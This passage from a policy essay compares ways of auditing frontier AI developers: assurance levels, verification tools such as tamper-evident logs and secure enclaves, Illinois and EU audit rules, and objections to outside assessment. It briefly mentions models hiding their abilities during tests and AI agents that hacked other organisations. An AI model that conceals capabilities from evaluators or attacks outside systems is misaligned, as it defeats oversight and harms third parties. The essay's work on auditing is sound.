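Brundage and colleagues describe a common mistake they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the released chatbot may be safe while an internal research model has no safeguards, or a developer may change a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and a company can protect its product well but its model weights badly.

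Their proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far an audit rules out such errors, and whether it could detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
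| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
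| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records from all infrastructure; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The costs are rough guesses, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

An AAL-1 audit couldn't settle the claim about internal monitoring because it examines one system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 audit could check a sample of internal uses. Only the top two levels would give much protection against a developer that was hiding some of those uses.

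Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest this group could include any company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. They describe AAL-1 as the best existing practice in January 2026. Since then, METR's employee-like access at Anthropic has come closer to what AAL-2 requires, at least for the subjects METR reviews.

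The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, weren't feasible when the proposal came out. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Developers would first need reliable ways to account for all their computing power and to show that nobody had tampered with the records. AAL-3 also poses an institutional problem that better technology won't solve, because someone other than the company must pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's new system.

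### What technical tools can prove

Several tools can replace trust in a company's word with evidence that is hard to fake, but each proves only part of a claim.

In a **tamper-evident log**, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. A company could still rebuild the whole log or delete its latest entries, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint.

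With **hardware attestation**, a chip signs a statement of which software it is running. A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. An auditor can run a secret test on a secret model inside an enclave without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

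A **cryptographic proof** can show that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the data behind it. For example, the bank could keep its log private and still prove that every entry names an agent. **Compute accounting** tracks how a developer uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
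|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the fingerprint | Whether the agent recorded everything it did |
| Hardware attestation | This machine runs this software | What other machines run |
| Secure enclave | This test on this model gave this result | Whether customers get the same model, and whether the test was any good |
| Cryptographic proof | This calculation on this data gave this result | Whether the data were true and complete |
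| Compute accounting | The recorded uses explain the computing power of the chips it covers | Chips outside the system |

None of these tools would find the bank's 171 missing agents. Compute accounting comes closest, but it only works for a developer that runs its own chips, and the bank's agents send requests to someone else's model. The bank still has to search its invoices and network traffic to find them.

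The tools also provide little evidence that a control works. For example, a complete, unaltered log of an agent's actions won't help stop the agent if nobody reads it in time.

### Illinois: an annual audit that the developer pays for

The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), from the Illinois General Assembly, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

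The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still needs the developer's goodwill to get next year's contract. The audit provisions don't require developers to change auditors periodically, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's tests.

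The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls. It must also explain the method and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The audit could catch broken promises because the framework section requires a developer to follow its own framework, but a developer with a vague framework could still pass easily.

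Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must keep the unredacted report, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to it. The law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some.

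Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. A developer that heeds the warning may prefer an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing.

### Europe: evaluators whom the regulator chooses

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

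Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may include model weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would let the developer watch the evaluation. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months.

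| | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When | Every year from 2028 | When the AI Office decides to evaluate |
| Who appoints the auditor | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays | The developer | The Commission, when it hires outside experts |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Article 92 requires no publication |

The European rules come closer to Gujarat's new system because the developer can't choose a lenient evaluator. The Illinois audits will be regular, and the public will see at least part of each one. A law could combine these strengths by having the state appoint the auditors and charge developers for the audits. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its law, so it has a way to collect the money.

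Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations, though lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Office is still working out some of its methods, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

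American developers may have auditors well before the Illinois deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Here too, the companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB's role in financial auditing, that would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

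### Cost, secrecy, scarce auditors and false comfort

**Cost** is a weak objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just over the Illinois threshold, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. The objection is stronger for a start-up, which is one reason to have cheaper levels of assurance. At two hours each, the bank's 59 tests would take one person about three weeks. Finding the missing agents would probably cost more, but the bank needs to know about them anyway.

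**Secrecy** is a more serious concern, because an auditor who sees model weights or security plans could leak them. Companies already manage similar risks during mergers by letting a small team examine confidential files in an isolated environment and keeping that team away from commercial decisions. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on site. These measures protect the company's secrets but don't help the public judge what the auditor left out. They also can't eliminate the risk that an auditor who works for two rivals will carry ideas from one to the other.

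Auditors are scarce, and this will probably limit progress more than money does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Training more people won't be enough if AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports.

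But much of the work doesn't need expertise in frontier AI. An ordinary IT auditor can check whether a log works, who can copy a file or whether a named executive approved a release. The scarce specialists could then focus on questions such as whether a model hides its abilities during tests. Expanding auditing quickly is also risky, as the allegations against Delve suggest.

The hardest objection to answer is that outside assessment can give false comfort, whereas a regulator with no audits would at least know that it lacked information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Gujarat's old audit system is evidence that this can happen, because it gave plants certified reports of compliance while most of them exceeded the particle limit.

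Backchecks are the best defence because they measure how often auditors are wrong. Without them, a reader can ask the auditor what finding would have made the company fail and how many of the auditor's clients have failed. If no result would have counted as a failure, the audit is little better as evidence than the company's own statement.
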